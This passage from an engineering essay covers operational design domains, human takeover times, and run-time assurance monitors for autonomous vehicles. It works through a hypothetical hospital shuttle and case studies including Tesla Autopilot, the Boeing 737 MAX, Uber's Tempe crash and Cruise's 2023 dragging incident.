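A month later, a storm in Atlanta showed the weakness of that substitute. Roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued an alert, and another empty car got stuck. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that these alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer the paper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as a burst water main. One passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. The car needed to recognise deep water to escape from it safely.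 The Next Web reported that Waymo still had no permanent fix.

In November the cars made the opposite mistake in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one stopped in front of water on that street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. Four days later the city's mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause again before a forecast storm, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). The company responded similarly to a November recall over closed freeway lanes, withdrawing from freeways while it worked on a remedy.

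The shuttles' 5 cm limit has the same defect. A shuttle could estimate depth from a detailed map of road heights. If the water's edge lies 30 cm above the bottom of a dip, the water is about 30 cm deep at its deepest point. This works only if the shuttle can see the edge and the flood has not washed the road away. It would be simpler to base the limit on something the shuttle can observe, for example by excluding any water that hides the road markings. That would sometimes stop a shuttle at a harmless puddle, which is probably acceptable on a campus. ISO 34503 does not cover how a vehicle should monitor its ODD, so designers have to check for themselves that the vehicle can detect each condition in it.

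### Tesla Autopilot and the limit that nothing enforced

A car can usually tell what kind of road it is on from satellite positioning and a digital map. General Motors restricts its Super Cruise system to roads the company has mapped. Tesla intended its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, for limited-access highways, where no traffic crosses, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2017 that the driver had been using Autopilot on a road it was not designed for. The board, which cannot make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

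In March 2019 another Tesla driver died when the car, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing a different Florida highway. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. The contributing factors it listed included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers had such limits in place.

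Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to a system like Autopilot, because the driver supervises it and decides where to use it. The argument has some merit because, unlike a driverless vehicle, a car using Autopilot has a driver who can see crossing traffic. But SAE's definition covers any "driving automation system or feature", not just driverless ones. Tesla's argument also relies on the driver paying attention, and neither driver was paying enough. A sentence in the manual is a weak safeguard if the manufacturer knows that its system does not handle crossing traffic and the car can detect that it is on a road with crossing traffic.

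Under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The software update added warnings, as well as extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, but it did not confine the feature to those highways. In April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. California's regulator objected to Tesla's marketing, and Tesla avoided a licence suspension by dropping its "Autopilot" marketing terms. That change may give buyers a better idea of what the system can do, but it does not affect where the software works.

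The shuttles' designers can avoid this problem by making the software reject any route that leaves the map. Detecting other departures from the ODD during operation is harder.

### When the mission moves to new ground

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon. The following month, it attributed the failure to the software that estimated altitude. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped. To guard against faulty sensors, the software filtered out measurements that were far from its own estimate, so it rejected the correct reading and continued to reject measurements after that. The lander was still about 5 km above the surface when its estimated altitude reached zero. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

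The filter would have been reasonable over gentle terrain. But ispace changed the landing site after its February 2021 critical design review, when engineers approve the detailed design. The company named the change as a major contributing factor, because its many landing simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach.

A written limit on sudden changes in ground height might have helped, since someone could have compared it with a map of the new route. But the engineers would have had to realise that their filter made an assumption about the ground, and they would have needed a rule to revisit the analysis whenever the destination changed. The equivalent for the shuttles would be a new stop beside a multi-storey car park, where the satellite signal is poor. Adding it would change the target domain, even if it looked like a small change to the timetable.

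NASA's Ingenuity helicopter ended its mission over ground that did not suit its navigation system. The system estimated the helicopter's movement by tracking visible features on the Martian surface with a downward-facing camera, and engineers had designed it for flat ground with plenty of texture. On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, the helicopter was over steep sand ripples with few features. NASA reported that December that the system ran out of features to track about 20 seconds after take-off. Nobody could inspect the wreck, but NASA concluded that the helicopter most likely touched down while moving sideways too fast, hit the slope of a ripple and tipped, which snapped its rotor blades.

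NASA's decision to fly Ingenuity beyond flat, textured ground was defensible. The helicopter was built for up to five test flights and made 72. Nobody was aboard or underneath it, and it had already done far more than its designers had planned. Taking such a system beyond its original domain can be a good decision if the people in charge know they are doing it and can accept losing the system. A hospital has much less freedom to experiment because a failure could harm patients.

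### Operating limits in aviation and shipping

Aviation had binding operating limits long before anyone wrote an ODD for a car. An aircraft's approved flight manual sets limits on things like speed and weight, and US rules forbid pilots to fly outside them. The manual may also give a maximum demonstrated crosswind, the strongest in which test pilots showed that the aircraft could land. This is a legal limit only if the manual makes it one. Distinguishing limits from demonstrated values would be useful in an ODD too, because readers of "rain up to 4 mm/h" cannot tell whether the shuttles become dangerous at 5 mm/h or have never been tested in rain that heavy.

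Shipping rules also tie limits to the particular vessel. Under the International Maritime Organization's Polar Code, a ship's certificate for polar waters records its operational limitations, for example on ice conditions and temperature. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the "operational envelope", Rødseth and colleagues' adaptation of the ODD for autonomous ships. The envelope includes the capabilities of the human operators and the available fallbacks. The shuttles' six lines require a working data link to the control room but do not require anyone to be there.

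## Setting assumptions about the people who supervise, take over or share the road

A data link to the control room helps only if somebody there notices a problem and knows what to do. Designers who rely on people have to predict what those people will notice and how quickly they will act. They also predict the behavior of people who never agreed to help, such as the cyclist behind a shuttle or the visitor who steps out in front of it.

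### The tasks that designers leave over

Designers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that operators still have to do the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs, and operators often get little support in doing them. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, but the argument applies to anyone who has to take over from a machine.

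Taking over from automation requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong already. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot in both directions. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation may control the process like a beginner. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking manual control to get a feel for it, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that time.

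People cannot make up for this by watching closely all the time. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can be used instead, but somebody has to notice when it stops working. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that a company also cannot rely on unskilled people to do the monitoring, because they would not know what to look for.

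Training has limits too, because trainers cannot simulate unknown faults. They can only teach general strategies and let operators practise on rare events that are new to them. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

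Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, argue that designers cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance and so need the operator to act as their representative on site. When operators deal with an unforeseen disturbance, they complete the design for that situation. To do this well, they need to know the reasons for the design, for example before they override a safety interlock. Manuals usually explain how the equipment works but leave out these reasons.

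This division of labour suits a power station better than a road. Bainbridge thought people could shut a plant down by hand if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### Work as imagined and work as done

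Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, the job designers and managers have in mind, from work as done, which is what people actually do. Suppose the shuttles' manufacturer puts an attendant on each shuttle for the first six months, with a button that stops the shuttle. In the manual, the attendant stands beside the button and watches the road. In practice, the attendant spends much of the journey securing wheelchairs, holding crutches and telling visitors which building they want, and the hospital would complain if the attendant refused.

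Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators switched it to manual at night unless managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill to operators, who want to know they could take over if they had to. They may have been keeping in practice, which is sensible, but a designer who read only the plant's documents would have believed that it ran automatically all night.

Designers can find some of these differences by watching people do the most similar existing job. The shuttles' designers could learn how often passengers need help by riding the hospital's current minibus for a day, but they wouldn't learn how attendants behave after three months in which the shuttle has never needed them, when their attention is likely to be at its worst.

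### How engineers put people into their calculations

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The standard's term for the last of these is controllability. The ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, and D demands the most rigorous development. For hazards with the highest severity and exposure, the classes work like this:

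| Controllability class | People who can avoid the harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically everyone | None |
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

Moving a hazard from C3 to C1 lowers the requirement by two levels without any change to the vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* warns that controllability may be a problem when a vehicle has no crew. A shuttle passenger cannot steer, and many pedestrians at a hospital cannot jump out of the way. The shuttles' designers should therefore put most hazards in C3 unless they have evidence for a lower class.

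UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. The driver may be doing something else when the car signals for help. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop safely, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the signal before it begins that manoeuvre.

The other is an imaginary driver, competent and careful, and the automated car must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. When another vehicle cuts in, the imaginary driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the driver's car covers about 19 metres in that time.

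Assuming that people react quickly is cautious in a benchmark, because it makes the test harder for the car. The same assumption is risky when someone has to take over, because designers may give that person too little time.

Aviation engineers classify a failure by its effect on the flight, which can depend on how the pilots respond. Under US guidance, a "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. If engineers assume that pilots will keep a failure from becoming catastrophic, they may accept it 10,000 times as often.

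### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 129 studies that measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a critical event. An earlier review of 25 studies had found average times from 1.14 to 15 seconds, with a mean of 2.96 and a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds.

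The extremes come from very different experiments. In one, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. In the other, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they took an average of 19.8 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. They may not have needed that long, since they had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

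Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent or when they could hear or feel the request. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age made no consistent difference.

Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest people take, and those people matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 and followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of high values, half the drivers would respond within 2.7 seconds. But one in 20 would need more than 5.8 seconds, and one in 100 more than 8. A designer who allowed twice the average (6 seconds) would still give about 4% of drivers too little time.

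One earlier review considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged ten seconds enough. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 therefore look reasonable, but the evidence has weaknesses. Martens and Zhang caution that their analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still steer the wrong way. Almost all the experiments also took place in simulators, where participants were in no danger.

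For the hospital shuttles, the designers might assume that an attendant presses the stop button 1.5 seconds after a danger appears. From 25 km/h, with the same gentle braking as before, the shuttle would stop in about 26.5 metres. An attendant who is fastening a wheelchair might take four seconds, which would add about 17 metres and bring the stopping distance to about 44 metres.

### How many participants does a test need?

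Designers can test their assumption by exposing a sample of people to the failure. Guidance in ISO 26262 accepts 20 successes in 20 valid trials as suitable evidence for controllability class C2. But the class requires that at least 90% of people can avoid harm, which 20 successes do not quite demonstrate.

If a proportion *p* of all users can cope, the chance that *n* independent participants all cope is *pⁿ*. For 95% confidence, the testers find the value of *p* at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time. With 20 participants, *p*²⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.86. A perfect score therefore supports a claim that at least about 86% of users would cope, though as many as one in seven might not.

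| Participants, all successful | Proportion of users the test supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If 19 of 20 participants succeed, the test shows only that at least about 78% of users can cope. A test that allows for one failure needs 46 participants to show 90%. Good designs will also often fall short, because even if 95% of users can cope, the chance that 29 participants all succeed is only 23%. ISO 26262 states that testing for class C1 may not be feasible because it would take so many people.

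These calculations account only for chance. They do not correct for unusually capable participants, such as engineers recruited from the manufacturer's own staff. Testers also cannot run ten people through the failure three times each and count 30 independent results. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already experienced one takeover in an experiment were faster the next time, so the later trials would also make users look quicker than they are.

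### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s in some unusual conditions. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single false reading could cause it to push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing classified this failure as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it with the controls. It also assumed that, if this was not enough, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail.

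On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's investigators, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, while other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down. It stopped when the captain countered it and started again five seconds after he finished. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. In March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

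The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded to an unintended MCAS movement. Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor behind the movement, so the pilots did not face the other alerts that the fault would set off. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and had described the result as catastrophic.

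Some investigators gave more weight to the pilots' actions. The NTSB objected to Ethiopia's final report because it thought the crew could have saved the aircraft by following the existing procedures. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had controlled the same fault by switching off the tail motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

This shows that recovery was possible, but Boeing's classification required almost every crew to recover. Two of the three crews that met the fault in airline service did not recover. If 99% of crews could have recovered, the chance of at least two in three failing to do so would have been about 1 in 3,400.

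Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the nose rises too far, and to leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The NTSB had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to make manufacturers consider the combined effect on pilots of all the alerts a failure triggers. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern alerting system, but in 2022 it exempted two remaining versions of the MAX, provided that Boeing added other safeguards.

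### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, which made her path hard to predict. Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere other than at a crossing.

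With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake dangerously. During that second, Uber relied on the safety driver. It had also disabled the automatic emergency braking Volvo had built into the car.

The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the video. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

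Uber's software and its safety driver were not independent safeguards. The better the software handled ordinary traffic, the less reason the driver had to watch the road, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Either of Uber's assumptions might still have seemed tolerable because of the other. A driver who always watched the road could make up for the software occasionally misunderstanding a pedestrian, and an occasional lapse of attention might do no harm if pedestrians almost always used crossings.

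After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored the drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Volvo simulated the crash, the braking system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

### An officer's hand signals

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars did not always respond correctly when police or other emergency workers directed traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and reports that it affected 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November.

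Perhaps the car treated the instruction as over once its sensors could no longer detect the person giving it. A human driver told to stop by an officer would normally stay put while a lorry passed between them. Waymo could have unknowingly built in the assumption that officers always remain visible, through software that relied too heavily on what the sensors were detecting at that moment.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* (2026), Hogan argues that driving is a social activity, not just a matter of following rules. He asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads to a highway where the car isn't allowed to drive. Hogan expects companies to solve such problems through recalls as they come up. That seems too slow for hand signals, which designers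 could have studied by watching traffic at large sporting events.

The hospital will have similar cases, because porters and security guards direct traffic when the air ambulance lands. The designers could make a shuttle stop for anyone who raises a hand, since a mistake would usually delay it by only a few seconds. Following a signal to go is riskier, so the shuttle could require confirmation from the control room first. It would also need to keep following an instruction to stop until someone cancelled it.

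In a letter, NHTSA complained of driverless vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones.

A design meant to accommodate other road users can still misjudge what they need. Waymo built its cars to avoid holding up buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, when children may still be crossing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed.

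### Relying less on people

Designers who doubt an assumption about how quickly people react can allow for slower reactions. If the shuttles' attendants may take four seconds to react instead of 1.5, reducing the top speed from 25 to 17 km/h keeps the stopping distance at about 26.5 metres. This is cheap and needs no new technology, but it makes patients' journeys longer and doesn't help if an attendant never notices the danger.

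Designers can also test how people respond to a failure that surprises them. Participants should be doing their ordinary tasks, and the failure should come after a long uneventful period, with all the alerts and confusion that would accompany it in service. If each of 299 attendants rode for 45 minutes before a single surprise, the rides alone would take about 224 hours. Rides for the 29 attendants needed for a 90% claim would take about 22 hours, which any manufacturer could manage. Even then, people who know they are in a test may be more alert than they would be on an ordinary working day.

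The remaining option is to stop relying on a person to intervene. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and stopping a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h is usually both. If the shuttle detects people and stops by itself, a slow attendant matters much less. In Tempe, Volvo's standard emergency braking would probably have been a better safeguard than Uber's human operator.

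However, automation may only move the work to someone else. A shuttle that stops whenever it is unsure needs somebody to get it moving again, perhaps a remote assistant who is also responsible for other vehicles. Automation may also create problems for people outside the company. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* mentions 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference from robotaxis. Nobody could show that these incidents had harmed anyone, but they delayed crews and distracted them from emergencies.

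No design can avoid assumptions about people, so some engineers would argue that critics can always find one to blame after an accident. The automation expert Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that removing the driver moves human error from the driver at the end of the chain of events to the programmers at the beginning. A driverless car also depends on its passengers in new ways. In February 2023 a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street and held up the traffic behind it because someone had not fully closed a back door.

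Designers can often choose which assumptions to make, and some cause much less harm than others when they are wrong. If designers assume that any pedestrian near the kerb will step out, a shuttle will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, whereas if they assume that pedestrians will wait, it may hit someone. The cautious assumption still relies on standing passengers to keep their balance whenever the shuttle slows. Motorised doors would let the hospital avoid Waymo's problem with the back door, but the designers would then be relying on passengers to keep their crutches out of the way.

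## Choosing what to decide in design and what to leave to operation

Designers who cannot predict a situation can leave part of the decision until the system is in it. They must still settle in advance how the system will decide, what it may do and how long it may take. For the campus road that closes when the air ambulance lands, the shuttles' designers have four options, listed here by how much they defer, from least to most.

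| Option | On the helicopter road | Information gained in operation | Delay added | What designers must still settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Never use the road | None | None | The rule |
| Monitor with a simple fallback | Stop if there is a barrier across the road | Whatever the monitor measures | Usually a fraction of a second | What to measure, when to switch, what the fallback does |
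| Self-adaptation | Find another route, and learn when closures are likely | Changes in the surroundings and in the shuttle's own performance | Often seconds, and longer for learning | What the software may change, and which results count as better |
| Request to a person | Ask the control room whether the road is open | Human judgement and local knowledge | Seconds to minutes | When to ask, what to do while waiting, how many people to employ |

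A fixed rule is easy to test and makes a shuttle's behaviour predictable to other people. But the road closes for only 50 of each shuttle's 4,380 service hours a year, so a rule that always kept shuttles off it would also exclude them for the 4,330 hours when it is open. Asking the control room lets shuttles use the road during those hours, and the person who answers may have just spoken to the helicopter crew. But asking is too slow when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, because a shuttle at 25 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. Designers therefore usually use rules and monitors for urgent decisions and leave those that can wait to people.

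### Run-time assurance

Engineers can rarely prove that complicated software, such as a learned driving system, is safe in every situation. Run-time assurance lets them use it anyway, by adding a simpler mechanism that overrides it when necessary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common version called the Simplex architecture. On a shuttle it would work like this:

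1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "continue at 25 km/h".
2. The monitor works out whether the shuttle could still stop in time if it obeyed that command for a moment longer.
3. The switching rule passes the command on if the answer is yes, and otherwise gives control to the backup.
4. The trusted backup carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as braking to a stop.

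The monitor has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. A shuttle at 25 km/h needs 19.5 metres to stop with its usual gentle braking. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the shuttle moves 0.7 metres between checks, so the backup must take over when an obstacle is about 20.2 metres away.

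The designers could let the monitor wait longer by having the backup system brake harder. Braking at 3 metres per second squared instead of 1.5 would stop the shuttle in about 11.5 metres, but standing patients might fall. Some vehicles cannot stop as a backup. An aeroplane can circle safely instead, and a spacecraft can move into a safe orbit.

Designers also need a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it takes over as soon as the danger has passed, it may immediately recreate the danger, and the shuttle would lurch as control switched back and forth. The backup can instead keep control until some further condition holds, for example until a person has checked the shuttle.

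Engineers can work out beforehand the rule for switching to a backup manoeuvre, or have the vehicle simulate that manoeuvre as it drives. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Rules worked out beforehand need little computing power, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that they become overcautious when the calculations behind them classify too few situations as safe.

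Run-time assurance is attractive mainly because engineers can verify the monitor and backup without understanding the complex controller, and need not verify them again when that controller changes. But the guarantee depends on their model of the vehicle. If a shuttle met an unforecast patch of ice and could decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared, the backup would take over at the usual distance and the shuttle would still hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h.

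A vehicle can also avoid every collision and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most existing methods check for collisions and road boundaries, not for whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A shuttle that stopped safely for every shadow that might be an obstacle would pass those checks but deliver its passengers late.

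### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The monitor in this example calculates stopping distances from sensor data. If the camera software fails to recognise a hospital bed in the road, the monitor may calculate that the way is clear. Engineers therefore also monitor the perception software.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they check for. Some check whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), which works only for limits the vehicle can sense. Others check for inputs unlike the training data, or for signs that the model is making a mistake.

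An unfamiliar input does not always cause a mistake. A model may correctly recognise a pedestrian in a costume it has never seen, yet miss one in an ordinary coat. Dario and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge a monitor that detects the model's mistakes by whether the model was wrong, not by whether the input was unusual.

All three monitors were built for software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The monitor for unfamiliar pictures measures brightness, colour saturation and two aspects of visual detail, and flags any picture with an extreme value for one of them. The suggested limits exclude, for example, the most extreme 1% of training values.

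Even a limit like that could cause many false alarms. If each of the four tests flagged 1% of ordinary pictures and the tests were independent, together they would flag about 3.9%. A shuttle that checked one picture a second for 12 hours would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day, though many would come in bursts because successive pictures are similar. The designers could set the monitor to flag only more extreme values, but it would then miss more of the pictures that matter.

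Monitoring a driving model's internal representations may be less useful for predicting failures than engineers expect. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared ways of predicting when two driving models would fail. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a failure as riskier than a success, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

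For a model that maps nearby lanes, monitors that checked for unfamiliar patterns in the model's internal signals scored at most 0.73. A monitor trained on those signals to predict errors scored 0.78, and one that used only the finished map scored 0.83. For a model that plans the car's path, a monitor using internal signals scored 0.87, and one using only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.92. In both cases, adding the internal signals to the better monitor did not clearly improve its score.

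This covers only two models and certain ways of reading their signals, but it is encouraging for outsiders. An independent firm could perhaps build a good monitor for the shuttles without access to the internals of the manufacturer's software.

### Do monitors share their designers' blind spots?

The people who choose what a monitor checks usually know the same things as the people who designed the system, and may be the same people. If nobody on the team has thought of a bed in the road, the camera software may not recognise one and the monitor may not check for one. Training the monitor on the same data as the system would make this worse.

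*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) partly supports this objection. A monitor given descriptions of a system's known types of failure detected new failures earlier. In 300 runs in a different building, every monitor tested did worse, although the one with the descriptions still did best. Some of the benefit of knowing about past failures therefore seems to depend on where they happened.

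One response is to use sensors that fail in different ways. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to the pictures but left the records of the aircraft's position unchanged. The position monitor could not detect these changes, so they also used monitors that examined the pictures or the model's response to them. Similarly, a shuttle's lidar could detect a solid object where its camera software recognised nothing.

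The shuttles could also share what they detect. Saidi (2023), in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, warns that sharing more information does not always improve knowledge. Suppose four vehicles approach a junction and only the nearest can see a pedestrian clearly. Under a majority vote, the other three could overrule it, but always trusting the nearest vehicle fails whenever that vehicle is wrong. The hospital's 20 shuttles would also run the same software, so they might all fail to detect the same bed.

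I think no single safeguard fully answers the objection, but broad physical limits come closest, because they don't require designers to foresee why something has gone wrong. For example, the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system called Auto GCAS, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have done the same for a pilot who was distracted or had misread the instruments, because it did not need to detect that the student was unconscious.

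Hobbs and colleagues describe how much the system's designers still had to foresee. The system needs an accurate map of the terrain. It must not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions because pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them, and one pilot thought a single false activation would be enough.

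To decide when the system should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded from this that the system would not annoy pilots if it waited until they had less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash.

For the shuttles, a broad physical limit might be to stop for any solid object in the way, whether or not the software can identify it. The designers would not have to anticipate beds, but they would still have to decide how small an object can be before the shuttle ignores it and what the shuttle should do after stopping.

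### Cruise's fallback in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi braked but hit her at about 30 km/h, and a front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

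About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

The taxi was carrying out a fallback that Cruise had designed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software also misjudged the taxi's location and did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

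The investigators found no hardware or software fault. The taxi was seeking a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. An engineer could also satisfy the definition without asking whether the manoeuvre to reach that condition might hurt someone.

Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the taxi to move promptly because the city had complained about taxis blocking its streets. The public version of the investigation does not confirm this. Koopman thinks the taxi should have waited for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to move. Cruise's assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging.

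Two broad physical checks limited the harm. Before the impact, the software had lost track of the woman but still detected something in the road, treated it as a possible person and braked. While the taxi was dragging her, one of its wheels slipped, and the software stopped the taxi without identifying the cause. The taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Cruise changed the software so that the taxi would have stayed still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At 820,000 miles a year, the hospital fleet would have such a collision once every 12 to 120 years, so the shuttles' designers could not expect to discover such a flaw from the hospital's experience.

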